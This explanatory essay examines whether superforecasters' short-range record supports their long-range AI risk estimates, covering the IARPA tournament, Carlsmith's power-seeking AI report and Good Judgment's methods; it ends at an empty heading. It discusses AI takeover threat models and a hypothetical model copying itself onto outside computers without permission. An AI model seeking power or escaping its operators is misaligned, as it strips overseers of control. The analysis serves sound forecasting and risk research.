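# The limits of superforecasting on long-range AI risk, and Good Judgment's answers

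## What superforecasters have been shown to do

Superforecasters are people who assign more accurate probabilities to world events than almost everyone else who answers the same questions. The name comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence services funded between 2011 and 2015, and is now a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the winning team. Forecasters in the tournament answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012, and most of the questions had an answer within months. Since then, researchers have also asked superforecasters how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, or human extinction, by dates such as 2070 or 2100.

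Nobody can check directly for decades whether forecasters with a good record on questions of a year or two are also good at forecasting long-range AI risk. Any answer has to be based on how they built that record and how much of their success depended on finding out quickly whether they were right.

### The tournament

The organiser was IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based teams entered, and each had to submit a daily probability for every open question, using any method it liked. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock had already spent some twenty years collecting predictions from political experts, with discouraging results. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalled that when those experts said they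 were 85% sure of something, it happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

The IARPA tournament went much better. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. IARPA dropped teams that missed its accuracy targets, and only the Good Judgment Project remained after two years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021).

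Tetlock and Mellers used the contest to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, to join a team, or to trade in a prediction market (where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens). Some volunteers in each group also took one of two short training courses. After the first year, the researchers picked the five best performers from each of the twelve combinations of group and training. They put these 60 people, about the top 2%, into five elite teams for the second year.

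This was partly a test of whether the 60 had been lucky. If chance had put them at the top of a table of two thousand people, they should have fallen back towards the average the next time. They didn't, and they beat every other group by a wide margin. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters. Luck may therefore have played some part in who became a superforecaster, but most of what put them there lasted.

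In year two, though, the superforecasters also had better teammates than before, and they worked harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 on the regular teams. The researchers didn't have a group of equally good forecasters work alone, so the results don't show how much of the lead came from talent and how much from the teams and the effort.

### Scoring a probability

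A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on its own, so IARPA needed a way to score it. It used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over days and questions. What happened counts as 1 and what didn't counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and so gives a 10% chance to its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 2 is as bad as it gets. (Some researchers square only one of the two gaps, which halves all the numbers.)

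Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% but announces 90% should expect a score of about 0.50, which is worse than the 0.42 expected from announcing 70%.

Over the first two years, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found an average score of 0.30 among regular participants. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. The average hides a lot, however, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. For year two, Mellers and colleagues broke the scores down by when people made their forecasts, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

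| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters in the first week a question was open were about as accurate as untrained individuals in the last. Kokotajlo quotes a similar comparison from Tetlock's work over all four years, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But the superforecasters' own error was more than three times as high in the first week as in the last, and the questions were short, staying open for 102 days on average in the first two years, with a range from 2 to 418. A question asked today about 2070 has a horizon (the time between the forecast and the date that settles it) about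 150 times as long as that average.

Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions into short, medium and long time horizons and found that people who did well in one group tended to do well in the others. The same held across regions of the world and types of question. This is decent evidence that superforecasters hadn't just mastered a narrow trick, but it doesn't show what happens to their skill far beyond 418 days. IARPA also picked questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, as Kokotajlo notes, so the scores are little evidence of how well anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

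### Where the accuracy came from

A 45-minute training course improved people's forecasts. The more effective version taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates where they had them, and watch for overconfidence. Its benefit lasted through a forecasting season of eight or nine months. Teamwork helped more than training. Team members shared news articles and questioned each other's reasoning. In the first year, trained teams scored 0.19 in the last week of a question, compared with 0.29 for trained people working alone (lower is better).

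The last gain was statistical. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had better records or put in more effort, averaged the results, and then usually pushed the average towards 0 or 1. Tetlock explains the push with the example of a CIA director whose five advisers each say there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain house. If each adviser relied on different evidence, together they know more than any one of them does, and the director should go higher than 70%. The project's formula would have turned 0.7 into roughly 0.85, which is about what squaring the odds does (7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9). The formula beat a plain average by as much as 60%, although Tetlock admits that it "did occasionally crash and burn."

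No one can work out from first principles how far to push a combined forecast toward 0 or 100 percent, so the statisticians estimated it from a tournament in which many questions closed and were scored. Whose forecasts deserve more weight also has to be estimated from such data.

### Calibration and base rates

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The tournament's forecasters were well calibrated, superforecasters most of all, though every group was slightly overconfident. Calibration was weakest when forecasters claimed certainty. When they said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

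Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Good forecasters also have to separate the events that will happen from those that won't, by moving their probabilities toward 0% or 100% when they have reason to. Superforecasters were much better at this too.

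Earlier studies had found good calibration among weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors. Mellers and colleagues point out that all three groups get clear, repeated feedback. Their own forecasters did too, since the project recalculated everyone's Brier score whenever a question closed.

The other habit behind the results is starting from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which starts from the details of the case. According to Kokotajlo, when the project's trained forecasters recorded which of the course's principles they had used, only the use of comparison cases had a significant positive link to accuracy.

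Forecasters who start from a base rate and update it can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, because such deaths had occurred in about that share of past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

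The 20% forecast was probably not a bad one, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But the only reason to believe this is that the same people answered many other questions, and the events they gave a 20% chance happened about that often. Nobody could tell from that one question whether the forecasters were good but unlucky or just poor.

### Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute

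Two organisations have continued this work, and they are easy to confuse because Tetlock is involved in both. He and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc. (Good Judgment), whose chief executive is Warren Hatch, a superforecaster and former Morgan Stanley portfolio manager. Hatch told the podcast Manifold in 2020 that the company had about 150 superforecasters on contract. Clients pay for forecasts on their own questions, subscriptions to sets of questions, or training. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, is a separate body that studies forecasting methods. Its work, as listed in *About FRI*, includes long-term questions about AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk. FRI, not Good Judgment, ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which put such questions to superforecasters and subject experts. When FRI launched, its staff called the early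 forecasting research "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap" for real-world use.

On 139 questions, the Good Judgment project's pooled forecasts beat the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market by 34.7%. The pool mixed superforecasters' forecasts with those of regular forecasters and combined them using the statistical formula. No data exist on how superforecasters alone did against the analysts on those questions. People often repeat the result as a claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%, and a summary in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record* still has it in that form. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in how people read its record, but two of its own staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have corrected the claim and conceded that loose wording on the company's website had added to the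 confusion.

Outside reviewers reached a similar view of the wider evidence. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts in the experts' own subjects. On AI risk, people most want the comparison with experts, since many of the rival estimates come from AI experts.

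Superforecasters are no longer alone in forecasting short-range questions well. FRI announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers do not yet know how well the agents' success will carry over to less traditional kinds of question, and the human record has much the same problem.

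### The working cycle

Hatch, who has put the method's limit at one to two years, teaches it as a short routine that anyone can follow. In an interview with Thoman, in *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting*, he listed the steps as starting with a base rate, writing a comment, exchanging views and updating, then advised keeping score. Only some of these steps would work as well on a question about 2100.

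Hatch starts by asking how things like this usually go. For a leader losing office or a clash at sea, forecasters can calculate a base rate from past cases. Where there are no past cases, they have to choose a looser comparison, and that choice can determine the answer.

Writing down reasons makes forecasters think more clearly and gives other people something to argue with, even without past cases and before the outcome is known. Hatch also uses the comments to check whether a forecaster was right for the right reasons, which can only be done after the question closes.

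Exchanging views also works at any horizon, because a colleague can spot a missing consideration in a forecast about 2100 as easily as in one about next March. Hatch told Manifold that reading other people's comments and rethinking might be 20% of the work and bring 80% of the accuracy, which is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. But teams are good partly because their members learn whom to listen to, which Hatch says they do by seeing who was right on earlier questions.

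Forecasters can update on news about distant events too, but it is hard to know how far a piece of news should change their forecast. On a question that closes in three months, a forecaster soon learns whether they overreacted.

Forecasts can't be scored without outcomes. "To get better, you need feedback," Hatch told Thoman, and the tournament supplied a great deal of it. Superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions each in year two, and nearly all of those questions closed within about a year. Mellers and colleagues listed "a long delay before feedback" (about three and a half months) among the features of the tournament that should have made skill hard to acquire.

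## Why the skill may not carry over to AI risk

Critics of long-range AI forecasts mostly accept superforecasters' record on short-range questions, and some are forecasters themselves, but they doubt that this record is evidence of skill on a question as distant and unusual as AI risk. Someone who gives a probability for 2070 or 2100 may never get feedback on it.

### Too few chances to be wrong

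*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists the lack of fast feedback first among the problems with long-range questions. A forecaster who took questions one at a time could make and check 160 predictions in a forty-year career if each question closed after three months, but only two if each closed after twenty years. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, mentions the shortcut of forecasting events that have already happened, but thinks it imperfect because it's hard to find anyone who doesn't know roughly how the last fifty years went.

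Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that the best test would be a series of experiments comparing different methods on many long-range questions, but each experiment would take at least ten years. He thinks the Good Judgment Project's questions covered periods too short for people to learn much from them about forecasting a decade or more ahead.

Even waiting for the outcome does little to show whose forecasts of extinction are better. In the XPT, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If people are still here in 2100, the squared error will be 0.0038², or about 0.00001, for the lower estimate and 0.03², or 0.0009, for the higher one. The difference is less than 0.001 (IARPA's version of the score would double it). Moving a forecast from 70% to 71% on an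 event that then happens changes the score by nearly seven times as much. If AI does cause extinction, the higher estimate was the better one, but nobody will be around to score it. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, repeats a joke that because users won't get a score if everyone is dead, they can bet low on extinction at the forecasting site Metaculus.

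One safe century would also barely change the odds between the two estimates. The chance of survival is 99.62% under the lower estimate and 97% under the higher, so someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right should end up giving the lower one only a 50.7% chance. Telling them apart would take many comparable cases, but there is only one humanity to observe. In 100 independent cases, the chance of seeing no extinction would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) if the higher estimate is right and about 68% (0.9962¹⁰⁰) if the lower one is, so seeing none would favour the lower estimate by about 14 to 1.

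The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record could reveal skill at forecasting very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another scoring formula, each would have to make about a hundred million.

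The estimate of a trillion questions is too pessimistic because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. At the tournament's pace of about 95 questions a year, a superforecaster would still need about a thousand years to answer them.

### Which past events count

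Hatch's routine starts with a base rate, and AI catastrophe has no obvious one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no comparison is perfect. They quote Tetlock's point that Greece leaving the euro looked unique but also belonged to larger groups, such as failed negotiations or countries withdrawing from international agreements. But they think extinction from AI is much further from anything in the record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have seen. Nobody knows how to extrapolate in the same way from past accidents to losing control of a machine far more intelligent than people.

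Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find base rates anyway. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any job a person can.) These are some of the resulting figures for extinction over fifty years:

| Comparison | Weighted average | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a much more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 67% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
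| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The average in the top row is more than a thousand times the average in the bottom row. Freitas-Groff's starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the comparisons.

The percentage in the row for inventions is less reliable than it looks. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the figure depends on a statistical assumption about how to treat a count of zero. Freitas-Groff's assumption gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions without an extinction, which is about 6% for seven inventions and 0.6% for eighty. Someone who counts gunpowder, dynamite and the hydrogen bomb separately will therefore get a lower risk than someone who counts them all as explosives.

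In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Steinhardt looked at both human history and the extinction of other species. Since 1500, catastrophes that killed at least 10% of the world's people within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 0.2% a year, which means a 5% chance over 25 years. They were epidemics, wars and famines, and new technology didn't directly cause any of them, which is mildly reassuring about AI. The record for other mammals is much less reassuring. About 34% died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate, and human hunters were probably a major cause. Humans were so destructive because they could adapt to new places and work together, and Steinhardt thinks AI systems may be able to do both. Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% from the historical count, based on personal judgement.

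The same choice divides people who have argued about AI risk at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 FRI project in which the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

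Critics of base rates call this "reference-class tennis," because each side argues from the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it's useful to know which one a person needs to reach a high or low number. Both points are fair, but a forecaster who kept choosing bad comparisons in the tournament would soon have had bad scores, while someone who chooses the wrong row of this table will get no such feedback.

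### Habits from short questions

Superforecasters may also have learned rules from questions about the near future that are wrong for the distant future. Sempere's example is the rule that things will change more slowly than you think. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any month. It has a 97% chance of lasting three months, so a forecaster who always bets on no change over that period will do well, but it has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting fifty years.

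A careful forecaster can do that sum but will find it harder to notice when the monthly chance itself is rising, because their sense of how quickly things happen comes from the years they have practised on. Sempere suspects that forecasters have adapted to a period of slow technological change, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. Forecasters may not be able to correct for this, since people often can't tell where a useful intuition came from.

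Keeping score can make the problem worse. Imagine a world with a 2% chance of a huge catastrophe each year. On average the first one takes fifty years to arrive, and until it does, people who say 0% every year have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. There's an 82% chance that the first decade will pass without a catastrophe, and anyone who picked the best forecasters at the end of it would pick the wrong ones. Something like this may already have happened in the XPT. Simple rules such as predicting no change did well on its near-term questions, partly because the rare events in them didn't occur, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

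Sempere has no data showing that superforecasters rely too much on this habit when they think about AI, so the argument is only a plausible guess. But Samotsvety's members also have good short-range records, and they expect AI to change the world more than FRI's superforecasters do, so people who forecast well over short periods can evidently still disagree about AI's long-range effects.

### Questions nobody can settle

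Some long-range questions have no clear answer even when the date arrives. Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to check how old forecasts of ten years or more had turned out. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". Another from the same year said there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a chess computer would count.

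Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities, so Muehlhauser usually couldn't check their calibration. The organisers usually had no plan to check the forecasts later. Muehlhauser therefore mostly couldn't tell whether long-range forecasts had been bad.

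Modern forecasters give numbers, and Muehlhauser recommends Good Judgment's question writers to anyone who needs help with precise wording, but questions about AI are hard to word precisely. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five different definitions of human-level AGI. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. To make the question answerable, its writers had defined matching human intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so watered down that the forecast didn't mean much for policy. They don't think exam results can even predict whether AI will replace workers.

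Measuring how much work AI has taken over can be just as hard. Sempere imagines a restaurant owner who designs a new menu that machines can cook, rather than automating the existing kitchen. Similarly, portable music players changed how people listen to music without automating concert halls.

"Loss of control" is harder still to define. A government might leave most of its decisions to AI systems that it could in principle switch off but never would, and reasonable people would disagree about whether it was still in control. Rosenberg and colleagues, who had to define "AI takeover" for their project, concede that their definition may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Sempere thinks that asking several overlapping questions helps, but that an idea like "disempowering humanity" remains very ambiguous.

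Warnings can also change what happens. If a forecast of high risk persuades governments to act and the disaster never comes, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the response worked. A forecaster could instead give the probability of disaster if governments do nothing, but once they act, nobody can check that forecast against an outcome.

### How far to defer

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) from power-seeking AI systems. It divided the argument into six premises. Superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment estimated the probability of each premise and put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. After considering how much weight to give their forecasts, he lowered his own estimate slightly.

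One reason was that he had read many of their arguments and they hadn't changed his mind. Without arguments he found persuasive, he wasn't sure how far to trust the numbers alone, particularly on long-range questions. He had also already known that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, and had allowed for it, so he learned less from further disagreement.

The last of the six premises was that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently took power from nearly all humans. This is partly an ethical judgment, which a good Brier score doesn't qualify someone to make. A forecaster who thinks such a future might turn out well will give the premise a low probability, and so a low probability of catastrophe, even if they agree with Carlsmith about everything that will happen.

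Carlsmith also saw a weakness in his position. Superforecasters may be best at judging how much each consideration should count, and that skill might not show in their writing, so their numbers could be good even if their arguments are unimpressive. He accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried.

### Compared with whom?

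One reply to the critics is that AI experts haven't had any feedback on their forecasts for 2100 either. Their answers aren't always consistent. Dickens points to a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median was 10% for the same outcome as a result of humans losing control of AI, although this is only one of the ways it could happen. Even Narayanan and Kapoor would give superforecasters' estimates more weight than AI experts' if they had to use either. They note that people often go into AI research because they already believe AI will change the world.

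This reply is a good reason to rank superforecasters above some of their rivals, but all of them could still forecast poorly. The critics also disagree about whether superforecasters' numbers are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. Sempere's point about slow change suggests that they are too low, and Dickens puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%. Doubts about superforecasters therefore aren't, on their own, a reason to be more or less afraid of AI.

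In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at FRI and then Metaculus, defends putting numbers on these risks even without a clear base rate. She argues that words like "negligible" hide disagreements, while numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds. In one of her examples, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance of happening. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of learning that the risk is one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The example supports Hickman in that nobody could have caught the mistake in a vaguer statement, but it also shows how easily people go wrong with very small probabilities.

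Defenders of superforecasters also argue that an AI catastrophe would partly be a political event. Governments would decide how strictly to regulate AI, generals would decide whether to let it control weapons, and a system that tried to seize power might have to defeat several armies. Superforecasters have a strong record of predicting what governments and armies do, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on either. This is a good reason to listen to superforecasters about how the world would respond to dangerous AI, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether anyone will build it or how hard it would be to make it safe. Even their political record comes from a time when no government had dealt with an AI more capable than its own staff.

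## How Good Judgment answers

Warren Hatch concedes much of the critics' case. He told Aviva Investors, a fund manager, that superforecasting can be very effective up to one or two years ahead, "because there is data for it." Beyond that, he said, forecasting gets harder, and at some point nobody can do it. He added that Good Judgment had been finding ways that might help.

Hatch was talking to investors about subjects such as the energy transition, and most of his other remarks on distant or unusual events are just as general. He doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the argument that superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AI risks decades away, so readers have to infer his answer from what he says about other subjects and what his company does.

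### Clusters and indicators

Hatch's main remedy for long horizons is the question cluster, a set of smaller questions that forecasters read together as evidence on a larger one. He explained why clusters are needed in Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. Every business wanted to know what market conditions would be like after the pandemic, but that question is too vague to score. A question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022 can be scored, but the answer alone won't help many people plan. Hatch calls this the rigor-relevance trade-off. A good cluster covers several sides of the big question (political, economic, security and so on) and keeps each small question precise.

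His other remedy is a "rough indicator", a single question from the cluster that seems to show how a trend will develop.

Suppose Good Judgment wanted to know whether people will lose control of AI by 2070. Its cluster might ask about three possible events by the end of 2028: a leading AI company reports that one of its models copied itself onto outside computers without permission, the United States starts to require government approval for new models, or an army lets AI choose targets without a person approving each strike. Superforecasters have a record over roughly that period, and they would get their scores in about two years. Good Judgment might pick the first event as a rough indicator.

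It's much harder to know what any of this means for 2070. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance of losing control. She thinks a reported escape by 2028 is 60% likely if the world is heading that way and 20% likely if it isn't, so she should give the escape a 22% chance (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2). If it happens, her estimate for 2070 should rise to about 14% (0.03 ÷ 0.22), and if it doesn't, it should fall to about 2.6%. A second forecaster also starts at 5% but thinks the escape is 25% likely if the world is heading toward a loss of control and 20% likely if it isn't. He gives the escape about a 20% chance, and if it happens, his estimate for 2070 should rise only to about 6%.

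These two forecasters will get almost the same score when the 2028 question closes, because they made almost the same forecast. The score won't measure their disagreement, which is about what the escape implies for 2070. FRI has looked for indirect ways to tell whether an indicator is informative, but nobody can check directly until 2070.

Combining several indicators is also difficult because they may overlap. If three events are each three times as likely in the dangerous world and are otherwise unrelated, seeing all three should raise a 5% estimate to 59%. If the three always occur together, seeing them should raise it only to 14%. Hatch writes that combining the probabilities in a cluster produces a comprehensive forecast and early warnings, but he gives no rule for combining them.

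Hatch also described to Aviva Investors a method for forecasting market returns over three and ten years. A large group of people submit their assumptions, read and vote on each other's comments, and then revise their assumptions. Good Judgment takes the median. Hatch called the method "really effective", but nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed.

A cluster about AI would still be worth having. Governments need to know whether models are likely to escape in the next two years, regardless of what that implies for 2070, and superforecasters have the right kind of track record for that question.

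### Writing the question

Hatch told Thoman that getting the question right is half the work. Early in the tournament, IARPA asked whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua. That could have meant ships passing through, roads cut through the jungle, or a golden shovel in the ground at a ceremony. Hatch thought the shovel would count, and in the end the ceremony took place but no further work followed. The head of Good Judgment's question team, who trained as a lawyer, now adds contract-like terms to each question that specify how it will resolve in different circumstances. Hatch said the team's failure rate that year was about zero.

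Terms like these would fix many of the problems with the invented question about an escaped model by naming the companies, defining copying, and saying whose account counts if a company and a government disagree. But Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that ambiguity becomes more likely the longer a question stays open, because the world has more time to change. For example, a question that relies on a news outlet's reports needs a fallback in case the outlet closes.

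A good lawyer can write in a fallback in case a source disappears. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* also describes a problem that is harder to guard against, a source that survives but changes. An organisation that counts AI accidents today might have new leaders and methods by 2060, and its count might no longer measure what the forecasters cared about. The question would then resolve without dispute but give a useless answer. Careful wording also can't settle whether a world run by machines that treat people kindly is a catastrophe, and nobody could resolve a question about human extinction if it happened.

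Good Judgment regards question writing as a skill that machines still lack. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, described a test in which a colleague, Chris Karvetski, wrote a detailed prompt asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT kept proposing questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto on the Security Council. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty counts and locations being available. Claude proposed a 50% threshold for sanctions without specifying how to measure them, and Grok often produced questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting had ended.

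Adler leads the question team and judged the results himself, on one topic, so these are examples rather than a measurement. They are also a year old, and Hatch said in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that by summer 2026 the company was building its own AI tools for writing questions. But people can easily make the same mistakes in questions about AI risk. AI companies may withhold relevant facts, as armies do with casualties, and a question that closes only after a catastrophe is of little use to a government, as is one that closes after a war.

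### The review of Carlsmith's report

Good Judgment's superforecasters addressed long-range AI risk directly when they reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report. The FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took it over, and it lists a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the work.

Twenty-one superforecasters, including ten with expertise in AI, independently gave probabilities and wrote reviews in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of the final forecasts.

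Carlsmith, not Good Judgment, wrote the six premises. Each is posed as a question that assumes all the earlier premises are true. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that can also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
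|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
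| *All six multiplied together* | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Overall estimate* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final figures for the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. So they thought it quite likely that people would have strong reasons to build such systems and would find it hard to make them safe, but very unlikely that this would end in catastrophe.

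Their six final medians multiply to about 0.2%, yet their median overall estimate was 1%. These figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the median can come from a different person on each question. For example, suppose one forecaster gives two premises chances of 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these gives 1%. But the forecasters' own estimates that both premises are true are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median overall estimate is 9%.

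Some individuals' answers were also inconsistent. One AI expert gave six probabilities whose product is 0.4%, but an overall estimate of 15%. Carlsmith had worried about this and added a question on it to the survey. People asked about the fifth premise have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, and they may find it hard to set aside the world as it is now. They may also avoid answers like 95% or 99% even when an earlier premise makes the next one nearly certain. Either habit makes the product too low when an argument has many steps.

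But in 2022, when the superforecasters worked alone, their medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their overall estimate of 0.3%. The review is therefore poor evidence that breaking up the question always lowers the answer. It does show that the same set of final forecasts can give answers that differ fivefold, depending on how one derives them. That is as large as the difference between the superforecasters' 1% and Carlsmith's 5%.

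Good Judgment also asked about AGI, and the final medians were a 12% chance that it would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The definitions differ, which may explain why the 40% is so much lower than the 80% for Carlsmith's systems by the same year. A machine could meet Carlsmith's definition by being better than anyone at hacking and strategy, without being able to do every job. Carlsmith wasn't sure that this difference justified so large a gap.

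The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. Both figures can be right because the 2.4% covers 130 more years. Taken at face value, they imply that more than half of the risk from AGI comes after 2070, which quoting only the 1% leaves out.

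The review didn't apply either of Hatch's remedies for long horizons. None of its questions closed within a year or two, and the earliest date in any of them was 2043. Some will probably never be scored. For example, if AI never does a trillion dollars of damage, nobody will find out whether 5% was a good estimate of what would have happened next.

Conditional questions are also easy to misread as questions about cause and effect, as Alexander explains with an example about elections and the economy. A government might ask how likely an AI catastrophe is if it requires approval for new models. The forecast could be higher with the law than without it, even if the law reduces the risk, because governments are more likely to pass such a law once AI looks dangerous.

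### Sparse data and sudden change

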